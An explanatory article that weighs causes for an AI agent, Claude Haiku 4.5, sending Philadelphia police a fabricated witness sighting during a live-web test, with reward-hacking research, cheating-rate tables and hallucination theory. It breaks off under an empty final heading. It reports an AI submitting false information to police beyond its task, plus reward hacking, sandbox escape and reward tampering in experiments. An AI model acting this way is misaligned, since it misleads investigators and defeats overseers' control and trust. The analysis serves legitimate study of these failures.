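# Why Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement for Philadelphia police: the competing explanations

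## What happened, and what an explanation must account for

On the night of July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, was running it through an automated test on live websites at the time. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for ten weeks. The company told the police in early October and published its account on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers several other incidents. Why the model did it is still disputed, and the answer matters because a fault in training needs a different fix from a gap in a list of instructions.

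### The model and the test

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring program or a human rater grades them, and the training makes the behaviour that earned higher grades more likely. The trained model still produces text, but it becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, so that some of its output works as commands to, say, a web browser (open this page, click that button, type these words into that box). An agent that makes up a witness statement can therefore send it to somebody through a web form, whereas a chatbot in a chat window would only show it to the user.

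Developers study agents through evaluations, tests in which they give a model fixed tasks, often many times, and record its behaviour. A transcript is the record of a single run, including the instructions, the model's output and each action it took.

Haiku 4.5 was nine months old when it sent the tip. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, describes it as a small, fast model that is particularly effective at coding and at computer use, the kind of clicking and typing that the test required. Haiku 4.5 is also a "hybrid reasoning" model, which can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Any such reasoning is included in the transcript.

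In the test, Anthropic had set the model to "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", a phrase that Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, carried almost word for word. Taken literally, this means the model had to look at whatever page came up, think of something a visitor might do there, and then do it. No person picked the page or the task. Anthropic had forbidden certain actions, such as logging in and making purchases, but had not forbidden sending forms.

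The purpose of the exercise is less clear. The press accounts call it a test without explaining further. A process like this could measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar sites, or it could produce realistic tasks for use elsewhere. In the second case, an "example task" would be closer to a writing exercise than to a task the model was meant to carry out, which affects how to interpret what it wrote.

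### The tip

In one run, the random selection turned up a page on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a public site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The page was about a single homicide, named a street, and included a tip form. It gave no description of a perpetrator, as Anthropic noted in its account.

The model wrote in the form, "I may have information regarding this case," and then, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It gave the street named on the page as the place and the period of the killing as the time, and ended by asking the police to get in touch if the information was relevant. It left the name and contact fields empty, and the form accepted the message anyway, so the site evidently took anonymous tips. The police say the model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia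 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), from a small site that follows AI incidents, gives the fullest text of the message and the fullest account of the circumstances. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) has the same message with one extra word, "same" before "time period".

The explanations rely on different parts of the message. The falsehood is mainly in the middle sentence. The model had seen nobody near that street, and the page gave no description for anybody to match. A caller might say "matching the description" after reading an appeal that included one. The street, the only concrete detail, came from the page. The rest is vague enough to fit a tip about almost any killing. The request for contact was useless because the model had given the police no way to make contact.

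The message also claims less than some of the headlines did. Its writer reports seeing somebody in the area, but not the murder. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) traced the word "eyewitness" to headlines at Fox Business and Gadget Review and found it in neither the police statement nor Anthropic's report, though this audit of the news coverage is machine-written and so needs to be used with some care. Still, a false sighting near the scene is a false witness statement in the ordinary sense, and an investigator who took it seriously could have lost time on it.

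### Discovery and disclosure

*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that the police said the tip went to spam and never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that would have vetted it. The police also said they saw no sign of a breach of their systems. ABC News noted that they did not explain why the message ended up in spam, and they did not disclose which homicide it concerned. The empty contact fields, the wording or something about the connection might have set off a filter. The screening on the police side was the only safeguard in the incident that worked.

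Anthropic told the police that it found the submission on September 28, 72 days after the event. The company then shut down the automated process responsible, which suggests that the process had been in use until then.

The Philadelphia police say they learned of the invented witness statement on Wednesday, October 7, and met with Anthropic the next day. In a note at the end of its report, Anthropic wrote that it had shared the finding on October 8, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Both accounts could be true if Anthropic first contacted the police on Wednesday and handed over its findings at Thursday's meeting, but that is a guess. Both sides went public on Friday, October 9.

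Most of the chronology rests on the police statement, and The Stochastic Parrot observed that the police attribute two of the dates, July 18 and September 28, to Anthropic. The July date has some independent support, because the police searched the site's tip records after hearing from Anthropic and found the entry. The September date rests only on Anthropic's account. The audit also notes that the police statement does not name the model; Anthropic identified it as Haiku 4.5.

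The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By its own dates the delay was 81 days, of which 72 passed before Anthropic knew and nine passed between Anthropic's discovery and the first notice to the police. Most of the delay was therefore a failure to detect the incident, and the complaint about slow reporting concerns only the last nine days. The police also said that their own safeguards did not make it any less serious for an AI system to present fabricated information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". They spoke of victims and grieving families, and asked technology companies to keep their systems from sending any false information to law enforcement.

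The police offered no theory about why the model wrote the tip. Anthropic wrote that Claude seemed to have been "producing example content for the task" and saw no sign that it had set out to deceive the police for some purpose, but added that its view of the cases might change with further analysis.

The report sorts unintended actions into four groups and places the tip among cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The other groups cover exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged all of these "significantly less severe" than the cybersecurity incidents it reported on July 30 and September 9, in which Claude models broke into real systems. That seems right in terms of damage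 done. But a case that did little harm can still have an interesting cause, and this one differs from most of the others in the report. The model entered false information in a form that any visitor could have filled in, without bypassing any access control, fee or technical limit.

### What is not public

Anthropic has published the tip's wording, a summary of the run and part of the instructions. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released the transcript, any reasoning the model wrote during the run, the full prompt, or the results of any repeat runs of the same situation.

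The transcript would probably be the most useful evidence. Since the model had to generate a task before performing it, the transcript should contain the task in the model's own words. "Fill in the tip form with sample information" and "report a sighting to the police" would support very different explanations. The transcript would also show whether the model received the page as a screenshot, the underlying text or both, and whether the site asked for confirmation before accepting the message.

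Any reasoning the model wrote before acting would be useful but not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what caused its action. A sentence such as "this is only a demonstration" would still be some evidence. The full prompt could show whether anyone had told the model that the websites were live, and whether the instructions included sample tasks that involved sending forms.

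A rerun is the closest thing to an experiment that the case allows. Researchers could give the model an offline copy of the same page many times and change one thing at a time, such as adding a line saying that the site is real, a rule against sending forms, or a description of a suspect. If the false sighting disappeared under one change but not the others, they would learn a good deal about its cause. Anthropic did similar work on the incidents it reported on September 9. It released a transcript to the public and tested edited versions to see whether the model would behave differently once the text made it clearer that the situation was not a simulation.

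Nobody outside the company knows how many pages the process visited, how many forms the model sent, or how many of those forms contained made-up statements. The public knows of one false tip, but can't tell whether such tips occur once in a million page visits or once in fifty. By contrast, the rate is known in another case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which came out two weeks after the report on the tip, covers a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic went through the transcripts of all nine.

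Anthropic said it withheld the names of the organisations involved, and some particulars of each case, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because the organisations had asked it to. Those are good reasons for the server break-ins in the same report. They are weaker for the tip, since the police named their own website and a public form is not a weakness that needs hiding. A better reason is to keep the homicide unidentified, and Anthropic did replace the street name with a bracketed note when it quoted the message. But a transcript with the same details blacked out would protect the family just as well.

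Most people know the case from press summaries, which have their own errors. AFP's story counts the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House about cases involving government agencies.

### Four things to explain

"Why did it do it?" combines several questions, which may have different answers. Words like "chose" and "invented" are used here to describe the model's behaviour, without assuming that the model meant anything by it.

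Random selection explains why the model was on a page about a murder, but not why it chose this task when it could have set itself something harmless, such as finding out from the page where the killing took place. Perhaps the form was the most obvious thing on the page to interact with, and a process that asks for tasks to perform will tend to lead a model to choose buttons and text boxes. Even so, an explanation must account for why the model treated a form for evidence in a homicide as ordinary material for an example.

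An explanation must also account for the invented observation. Once the model had settled on the form, it could have written that the message was a test the police should ignore, asked a question about the case, or left the box blank to see what the site did. Instead it wrote a false first-person memory of a sighting. This part made the news, and a gap in the instructions helps least to explain it, because permission to send a form doesn't account for making up what the form says.

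Typing into a form and submitting it are separate actions for a browser agent, and nobody else would have read the false memory if the model had not clicked submit. An explanation of why the model made up the text may therefore not explain why it sent it. Fortune mentions a separate case, on a government website that Anthropic did not identify, in which the model also submitted forms instead of stopping before submission.

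The last question, why nothing made the model stop, is partly about people. Several things might have halted the run: a reluctance learned in training, a rule in the model's instructions, software between the agent and the open web, or a monitor or employee reading along. On July 18 each of these was either missing or did not work, and for the next 72 days no review caught what had happened. The measure Anthropic announced on October 9, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, addresses this question but not the other three.

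One explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded finished tasks, including tasks finished in ways the designers never intended, and so may have given the model a habit of completing whatever it encountered. Another is that the false sighting was a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content that a model produces as if it were fact. Anthropic's own reading is that it was sample text, never meant to inform or deceive anyone. The model may also have mistaken the police site for a mock-up that was part of the test, with no one reading what it submitted. The plainest explanation is that the people who wrote the instructions were at fault, because they sent an agent onto the live web and left it free to submit forms.

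Several of these explanations could be true at once. A model might write sample text because it took the page for a mock-up, and send it because no rule stopped it. The explanations disagree about which condition mattered most, meaning which one Anthropic would have had to change to keep any tip from reaching the police that night.

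## Reward hacking and pressure to finish the task

Reward hacking is when a model earns its training score in a way the designers did not intend. In the usual example, designers ask a model for code and score it with a handful of tests. The model writes code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The code passes, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to do the same thing again.

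The reward-hacking explanation of the Philadelphia tip requires that Haiku 4.5's training sometimes rewarded workarounds, that the habit of using them spread to tasks very different from those where the model learned it, and that the false sighting was an instance of that habit. There is good evidence that training can reward workarounds, decent evidence that the habit can spread, and very little evidence that the tip was an instance of it.

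### Where the argument comes from

Most of the cases in Anthropic's October 9 report are examples of what the company calls persistence, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers. Persistence means that a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the restriction instead of stopping. The term doesn't specify a cause. Reward hacking could produce this behavior, but so could training that worked as designed. Developers want an agent to try another route when a page times out, and a model that has learned to do this will sometimes keep trying when it should stop.

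Anthropic linked misaligned behavior to training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31 after Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. It wrote that defects in training environments, which are practice settings with a task, some tools and a scoring program, are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". The defects it described were that some environments let a model cheat and some are impossible to solve without cheating. Anthropic suspected that these defects had contributed to the summer's incidents. It also saw recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal in those incidents, and said that cheating in training was not the sole cause.

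The August 31 post was published four weeks before Anthropic found the tip, so it cannot include a conclusion about it. The company's October comment about "example content" addresses the text's purpose and does not mention reward hacking. Anyone who says Anthropic blames reward hacking for the false witness statement is applying a general claim about training to a case for which the company offered a different explanation. Reward hacking could still be the cause, since Anthropic called its view provisional, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

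### When a workaround pays

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how training can favour workarounds even when the designers try to catch them.

Suppose a practice task asks the model to fill in a form on a page that is broken. The model can stop and report the problem, which scores 0. Or it can find a workaround, such as submitting something else that looks like a completed form. A workaround that the grader misses scores 1, the same as real success, and a workaround that the grader catches scores −k, where k is the size of the penalty. If the grader catches a share d of all workarounds, the average score for trying one is

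(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−k) = 1 − d(1 + k).

Stopping scores 0 and the workaround scores 1 − d(1 + k) on average, so training favours the workaround as long as d, the share detected, is below 1/(1 + k).

When the penalty is as large as the prize (k = 1), the threshold is 1/2, so the grader has to catch more than half of all workarounds before stopping becomes the better policy. When the penalty is four times the prize (k = 4), the threshold drops to 1/5. Suppose a grader catches 30 of every 100 workarounds. At k = 1, the 70 it misses earn 70 points and the 30 it catches lose 30, for an average of 0.4 per attempt, so training pushes the model toward workarounds. With the same grader at k = 4, the 30 caught workarounds lose 120 points, the average falls to −0.5, and training pushes the model toward stopping.

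The awkward case is k = 0, in which a detected workaround simply scores nothing. The threshold is then 1, so a workaround never does worse than stopping, and it does better whenever a single one slips through. A designer who thinks "cheating earns no points here" may suppose that this is enough to discourage it. It isn't, unless the grader catches everything. (Exams that give nothing for a blank reward guessing in the same way, which matters for the hallucination explanation.)

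The calculation also treats d as fixed, which makes the penalty look more effective than it would be, because some workarounds are easier to spot than others. If the grader catches 60 percent of crude workarounds and 10 percent of subtle ones, then at k = 1 the average reward is −0.2 for crude workarounds and 0.8 for subtle ones. Training would suppress the crude workarounds and reinforce the subtle ones, which would lower the grader's overall catch rate. At k = 4, the average reward for subtle workarounds would still be 0.5.

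The pressure to use a workaround is weak when the model can do the task properly. Honest success also scores 1, with no risk of a penalty, so training favors a workaround only if the model finds it more easily. The pressure is strongest when the task is impossible without cheating, because every point the model earns then comes from a workaround. This is presumably why Anthropic put impossible tasks next to hackable ones in its list of defects.

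### Did Haiku 4.5's training reward workarounds?

Training probably did reward Haiku 4.5 for cheating, at least sometimes. Its system card describes a test that Anthropic assembled from coding problems in its own training pool, choosing ones on which several earlier Claude models had tended to cheat. The pool therefore contained hackable problems, but no figure exists for how many points Haiku 4.5 earned by cheating on them.

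The best numbers come from a later period. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which lowers d in the calculation however good the monitors are.

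That figure mixes reward hacking with other faults, and it describes the environments of April 2026, six months after Anthropic released Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5's training may have used fewer environments, which people could check more thoroughly, but it also took place before the company rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. The figure for Haiku 4.5 could therefore be higher or lower than 10 percent.

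### How far the habit spreads

A habit learned on coding tests would have to generalise to affect how a model fills in a police tip form, which is a very different task. Researchers have studied this kind of generalisation in several ways.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed a mild example of a behaviour spreading beyond the setting where it made sense. Claude Mythos Preview, then still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training environments did mention a reviewer, but the model had started addressing one on tasks that didn't. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the behaviour appeared. The episode did no harm, but it shows the kind of spread that the explanation of the tip requires, in which a behaviour persists in a setting where it has no purpose.

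To find out what happens when the problem goes unchecked, Anthropic then trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. It tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, with another language model making up the response to each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in) and attacked simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model from before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less severely, if at all.

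The comparison with the earlier version makes this strong evidence, because the two versions differed in the extra training, which is therefore the likely cause. But that training concentrated on flawed environments, while Haiku 4.5 learned from a broad mix in which they were presumably a minority. Anthropic also reported that its alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking. The result for the public models even counts a little against the explanation, because they had also trained in some flawed environments and did not turn out like the experimental model. However, sending a vague message through a public form is a much smaller lapse than attacking a company's servers, so much less training in flawed environments might be enough to cause it.

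*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adds a comparison across training runs. Misalignment rose at about the point where models learned to reward hack, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to do so. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable in this context. Models trained that way still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on synthetic documents with the same message. The model adopted the belief and defended it under questioning, but it did not gain the protection.

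If only the act of cheating carried over, the wording of the prompt should have made little difference. A model that learns to do something against instructions seems to also learn how that act fits with the rest of its behaviour. It is hard to say whether this applies to the false tip, because nobody had told the model not to send forms.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a more direct test of whether minor cheating leads to more harmful cheating. The researchers trained a model on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm, then gave it tasks in which cheating would do serious harm. The rate of successful cheating on those tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent. In another version, the training tasks involved no oversight, and the rate of cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent.

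Those effects are large, but the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the habit didn't have to generalize far. The effect was also smaller in GPT-4.1-mini than in GPT-4.1, in both relative and absolute terms. If that pattern holds for Claude models, the habit would be less likely to spread this way in a small model like Haiku 4.5 than in larger Claude models. But two models from a different company are weak evidence for a general pattern.

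What spreads may be a goal, in which case the model behaves as though it were trying to get a high score and looks for signs of how it might be graded. It could also be a habit that once went along with high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example of such a habit. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

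Some observers expect the goal version, in which a model seeks reward, to become common. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current reinforcement learning probably pushes models toward reward-seeking even where cheating is impossible, because working out what the grader wants is also a quick way to earn the intended reward. The post acknowledges that other kinds of training push in the opposite direction. The habit seems to explain the tip better. A reward-seeking model on the police page would have to assume that the exercise had a grader who would be pleased by a false sighting. A model that habitually fills in any form it finds would not need that assumption.

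### Haiku 4.5's own record

The system card reports four results from Anthropic's pre-release tests of reward hacking in Haiku 4.5, all on programming tasks. Two come from hack-prone tasks, where the model could cheat by writing code that fits only the visible tests. Anthropic counted the cheats once with a classifier that judges whether a solution cheats, and once with altered, hidden tests that a genuine solution should pass. The other two come from impossible tasks, where the model could only give up or cheat. Anthropic ran these once with minimal instructions and once with instructions not to cheat and to say so if a problem was unreasonable.

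| Share of tasks on which the model cheated | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, classifier | 6% | 1% | 14% | 16% | 60% |
| Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | 3% | 1% | 7% | 6% | 38% |
| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 30% | 53% | 80% | 85% | 33% |
| Impossible tasks, anti-cheating prompt | 23% | 20% | 45% | 30% | 5% |

Haiku 4.5 reward hacked relatively little for a model of its time. Anthropic reported that its average rate across the tests was level with Sonnet 4.5's and about half that of its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. On the impossible tasks with minimal instructions, it had the lowest rate of the five models. These results count against a strong general tendency to cheat as the explanation for the tip.

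The last two rows, however, show that telling Haiku 4.5 not to cheat on impossible tasks lowered its cheating rate only from 30 to 23 percent, a cut of about a quarter. The prompt said plainly that giving up was acceptable and told the model to report the problem instead. The same prompt cut the rate by more than 60 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and by about 85 percent in Haiku 3.5. Haiku 4.5 started from a lower rate than most, and chance may explain some of the differences, but it responded least of the five models.

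Two other passages in the card suggest a tendency to finish tasks that is unrelated to cheating. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to track how much room it had left for its output and to keep reasoning "more persistently" when there was plenty. It wanted to reduce what it called laziness, which includes stopping early, giving incomplete answers and cutting corners. In a separate test, Haiku 4.5 showed a stronger preference than earlier models for engaging with harmless tasks over opting out. Anthropic found the size of that change surprising and treated it with caution. Together these make it a little more plausible that Haiku 4.5, given a form, would fill it in and send it. But Anthropic intended to make the model reluctant to stop, even if it didn't intend this result, so calling that reluctance reward hacking would stretch the term.

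The coding results also come from tasks very different from filling in web forms, but there are figures for later models on computer-use tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third party's digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 13.3 percent of impossible tasks that required it to operate a graphical interface, and on 3.8 percent when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0 percent, and on 31.6 percent with the discouraging prompt. The digest also lists fabricated input data among the shortcuts found in the review of Mythos Preview. This is the closest example in this literature to an invented witness, because the model made up something that the task needed and it lacked. It happened in a different and much more capable model, so it shows only that making up content can be a form of workaround.

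In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The finding comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in them. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. The test uses 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

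These figures mainly compare current models from different developers, rather than tracking progress over time. They don't show how Haiku 4.5 would have done in the same scenarios. Rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 53 percent of the impossible coding tasks in Anthropic's table, but it never cheated on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, where the worst of the 13 models cheated 13.9 percent of the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

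Gray Swan's definition is also broad. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deletes a 9,100-megabyte item that another team is still using. By that standard, the Philadelphia tip would arguably count as reward hacking, since the agent completed a task by giving the police false evidence. But if the definition includes every harmful way of finishing a task, calling the tip reward hacking only describes what the model did, without explaining whether a flawed reward taught it to do so.

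### The missing obstacle

Anthropic uses "persistence" to mean working around an obstacle that keeps a model from doing a task as given. The report's other categories mostly fit this description, with models getting past technical or payment barriers during ordinary work.

The clearest contrast with the police tip is another case that ended in forms on a real government website. In 2026 Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the applications were for nonimmigrant visas, that one was submitted in May and the other 19 in August, and that the department had not processed any when reviewers found the activity.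 It also reports that a different model sent the police tip.

That exercise called for a practice form. When it was unavailable, the agent used the real form. It could have stopped and reported that the page would not load, which scores 0 in the calculation above. Anthropic had described the general pattern in August, when it advised outside testers to make sure every exercise is solvable because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline. An agent that had earned points in training by finding substitutes for broken pages would behave this way, but so would one that had merely learned to be resourceful. The public facts are consistent with both explanations.

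The model faced no comparable obstacle in Philadelphia. The page loaded, the form worked, and the model was free to set itself a task that didn't involve the form. A practice site that loaded would probably have prevented the visa applications, but there is no equivalent fix for the tip because nothing was broken.

This is the weakest point of the reward-hacking explanation. Even if the visa case is a clear example of persistence, it would not by itself explain why another model, which had a working page, invented a witness.

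### The cheapest way to fill in the form

A defender of the explanation can reply that the model did face an obstacle. A tip form is for reporting knowledge of a crime, and the model had none. It could not complete the form truthfully, and inventing a witness was the easiest way to complete it falsely. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) comes close to this reading when it describes a form that asked anyone who knew something to come forward and a model that "wrote back as that person".

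The reply has some force because it accounts for the vagueness of the message and makes the incident resemble Anthropic's impossible tasks, where Haiku 4.5 cheated 30 percent of the time. If the model first decided to submit a tip and only then had to find something to write, it had created its own impossible task. The transcript should show whether events came in that order.

Whether inventing a sighting took the least effort depends on the aim. If the aim was to get the form accepted, a single word such as "test" might well have been enough, but the model wrote three sentences. The blank contact fields don't show that it was saving effort, since Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had told it not to enter personal data, which explains them just as well. The invention was the easy option only if the aim was to produce something that looks like a real tip. The model would have reason to write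 the extra words if something in its past had rewarded a convincing appearance.

The model may have practised on mock websites, with a grader that checked whether the entries in each form were complete and plausible. An entry of "test" would have failed, but a made-up, realistic one would have passed, because the grader had no way, and no need, to check whether anybody had really seen anything. After enough practice, the model would have learned to fill in any form with realistic inventions. Anthropic has not described Haiku 4.5's web training in enough detail for outsiders to confirm or rule this out.

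In that account, though, the model never hacked a reward. Invented entries are the right answer on a mock form that no real person reads, so training rewarded the behaviour the designers wanted. The model failed later, when it carried that habit over to a website where real people read what visitors send. The agent that ran to the right also did nothing wrong during training. A version of the "pressure to finish" explanation can therefore hold even if the model never cheated in training, and this version is more modest and probably more plausible than the original. If it is correct, closing loopholes in the scoring would not fix the problem, because the scoring had none.

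An experiment could distinguish these possibilities from the ones that do not involve reinforcement learning. Anthropic could show an offline copy of the police page to Haiku 4.5 and to a version saved before reinforcement learning began, and ask each to write an example task and the text it would enter. This requires no browser skills, which the early version might lack. If the early version invented witnesses just as often, rewards could hardly have caused the invention, though they might still explain why the finished model pressed the button. If only the finished model invented them, Anthropic could then search that model's training environments for forms that rewarded convincing answers.

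## Hallucination, lie or sample text

Haiku 4.5's training might explain why the model tends to fill in forms, but not how to classify the sentence "I recall seeing someone". Reporters have called it a fabrication, a pose and a hallucination, and Anthropic called it example content. A hallucination is a kind of mistake and a pose is a kind of deceit, while example content is neither.

### How "hallucination" entered the coverage

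On October 10, the day after the disclosure, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. published a short item on legal liability, *Claude AI fabricated murder witness accounts and sent a false tip* (2026). It used "hallucination" or its verb three times without giving a reason for the choice, apparently as the ordinary name for any false output from an AI system.

The item was a comment on an X post by Kalshi, a prediction market company, which credited Fox. The post's probable source is *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026), at Fox Business. That headline mentioned one eyewitness account, while Kalshi's post mentioned several, and neither used the word "hallucination". 24/7 Wall St. also wrote that the tip had "real investigative consequences", although the tip had gone to spam. The item is therefore weak evidence about the facts and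 no evidence about the cause.

Other reporters used wording that suggested deceit. Viviani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that the model "posed as someone with information", and "posing" is also in the headline of Landymore (2026), *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. People who pose usually know that they are not what they pretend to be. Viviani attributed the account to both Anthropic and the police, but Anthropic had written that the model did not appear to be trying to mislead anyone. The police described how the message would look to a detective and took no position on what the model was doing.

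An earlier embarrassment for Anthropic shows what people usually mean by "hallucination". Music publishers suing the company over copyright complained that one of its filings cited an academic article that didn't exist. Futurism's *Sacrificial RAM*, which covered the dispute, defined hallucination as "AI's knack for making up information that doesn't actually exist". Anthropic's lawyers explained that the article was real, but that Claude had got its title and authors wrong when they used it to format the citation. The Philadelphia case is different because nobody had asked the model for something that had a right answer, as the lawyers had.

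Futurism's definition covers the tip, since the sighting never happened, but it would also cover a short story or the name "Jane Doe" on a specimen driving licence.

### The research definition

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) draws a more useful distinction. It separates "intrinsic" hallucinations in automatic summaries, which contradict the source document, from "extrinsic" ones, which add something the source does not support. If an article reports a fire on Monday, a summary that puts it on Tuesday contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the article gives no cause, a summary that blames a faulty heater contains an extrinsic one, even if a heater did cause the fire. Later work applies the same distinction to chatbots and agents, where the "source" can be the user's instructions, a web page or the training data.

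The sighting in the tip is extrinsic, since nothing on the police page or anywhere else supports it. The phrase "matching the description" comes closer to contradicting the source, because it refers to a description that the page didn't include.

A researcher could apply this definition to the tip using only the text and what supports it, without seeing the transcript or establishing whether the model "knew" better. But the definition is meant for text that attempts to state facts, so a novel doesn't count as extrinsic hallucination. Whether the tip was a hallucination therefore depends on whether the model produced it as a report or as something else, which can't be determined from the definition.

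### Why models guess

The best-known recent account of the causes is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. It has a part about learning from text and a part about scoring.

Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Kalai and his colleagues proved that a model's error rate when it generates statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts statements into valid and invalid ones. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage of training. To illustrate, the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.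 It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

This does not make hallucination unavoidable, since a model can decline to answer. The part about scoring explains why models often don't. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a chance p of guessing correctly, and each error costs k points. The average score for a guess is

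p × 1 − (1 − p) × k.

A model with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average when errors cost nothing. "I don't know" scores 0, so the guess wins. If each error costs 3 points, the same guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, and the model does much better to admit ignorance. Guessing pays only when p is above k/(1 + k), which is 75 percent for a penalty of 3. (This is the formula for workarounds again, with the chance of being wrong in place of the chance of being caught.)

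The effect shows up in real scores. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. The older model scores two percentage points higher on accuracy alone. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and the newer model −0.04.

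Kalai and his colleagues proposed that the main benchmarks should state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. They did not think a few extra hallucination tests would help much while all the popular benchmarks kept rewarding guesses.

Wei Xing, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, replied in The Conversation that same month that the remedy might work and still fail commercially. Xing argued that users who often got "I don't know" would go elsewhere, and that measuring uncertainty properly takes more computing power than is practical for a free chatbot. This objection doesn't dispute the diagnosis. If anything, it adds a second pressure toward guessing, because users also reward confidence.

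*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Haiku 3.5, the predecessor of the model that sent the tip, handles questions about people. Some internal features push the model toward declining by default, and others, active for familiar names, switch that default off. Some hallucinations seem to occur when a name is familiar enough to switch it off but the model lacks the fact. So guessing isn't only a matter of scores, because a model with a working tendency to decline can still fail to decline in a particular case.

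### How well guessing fits this model and this form

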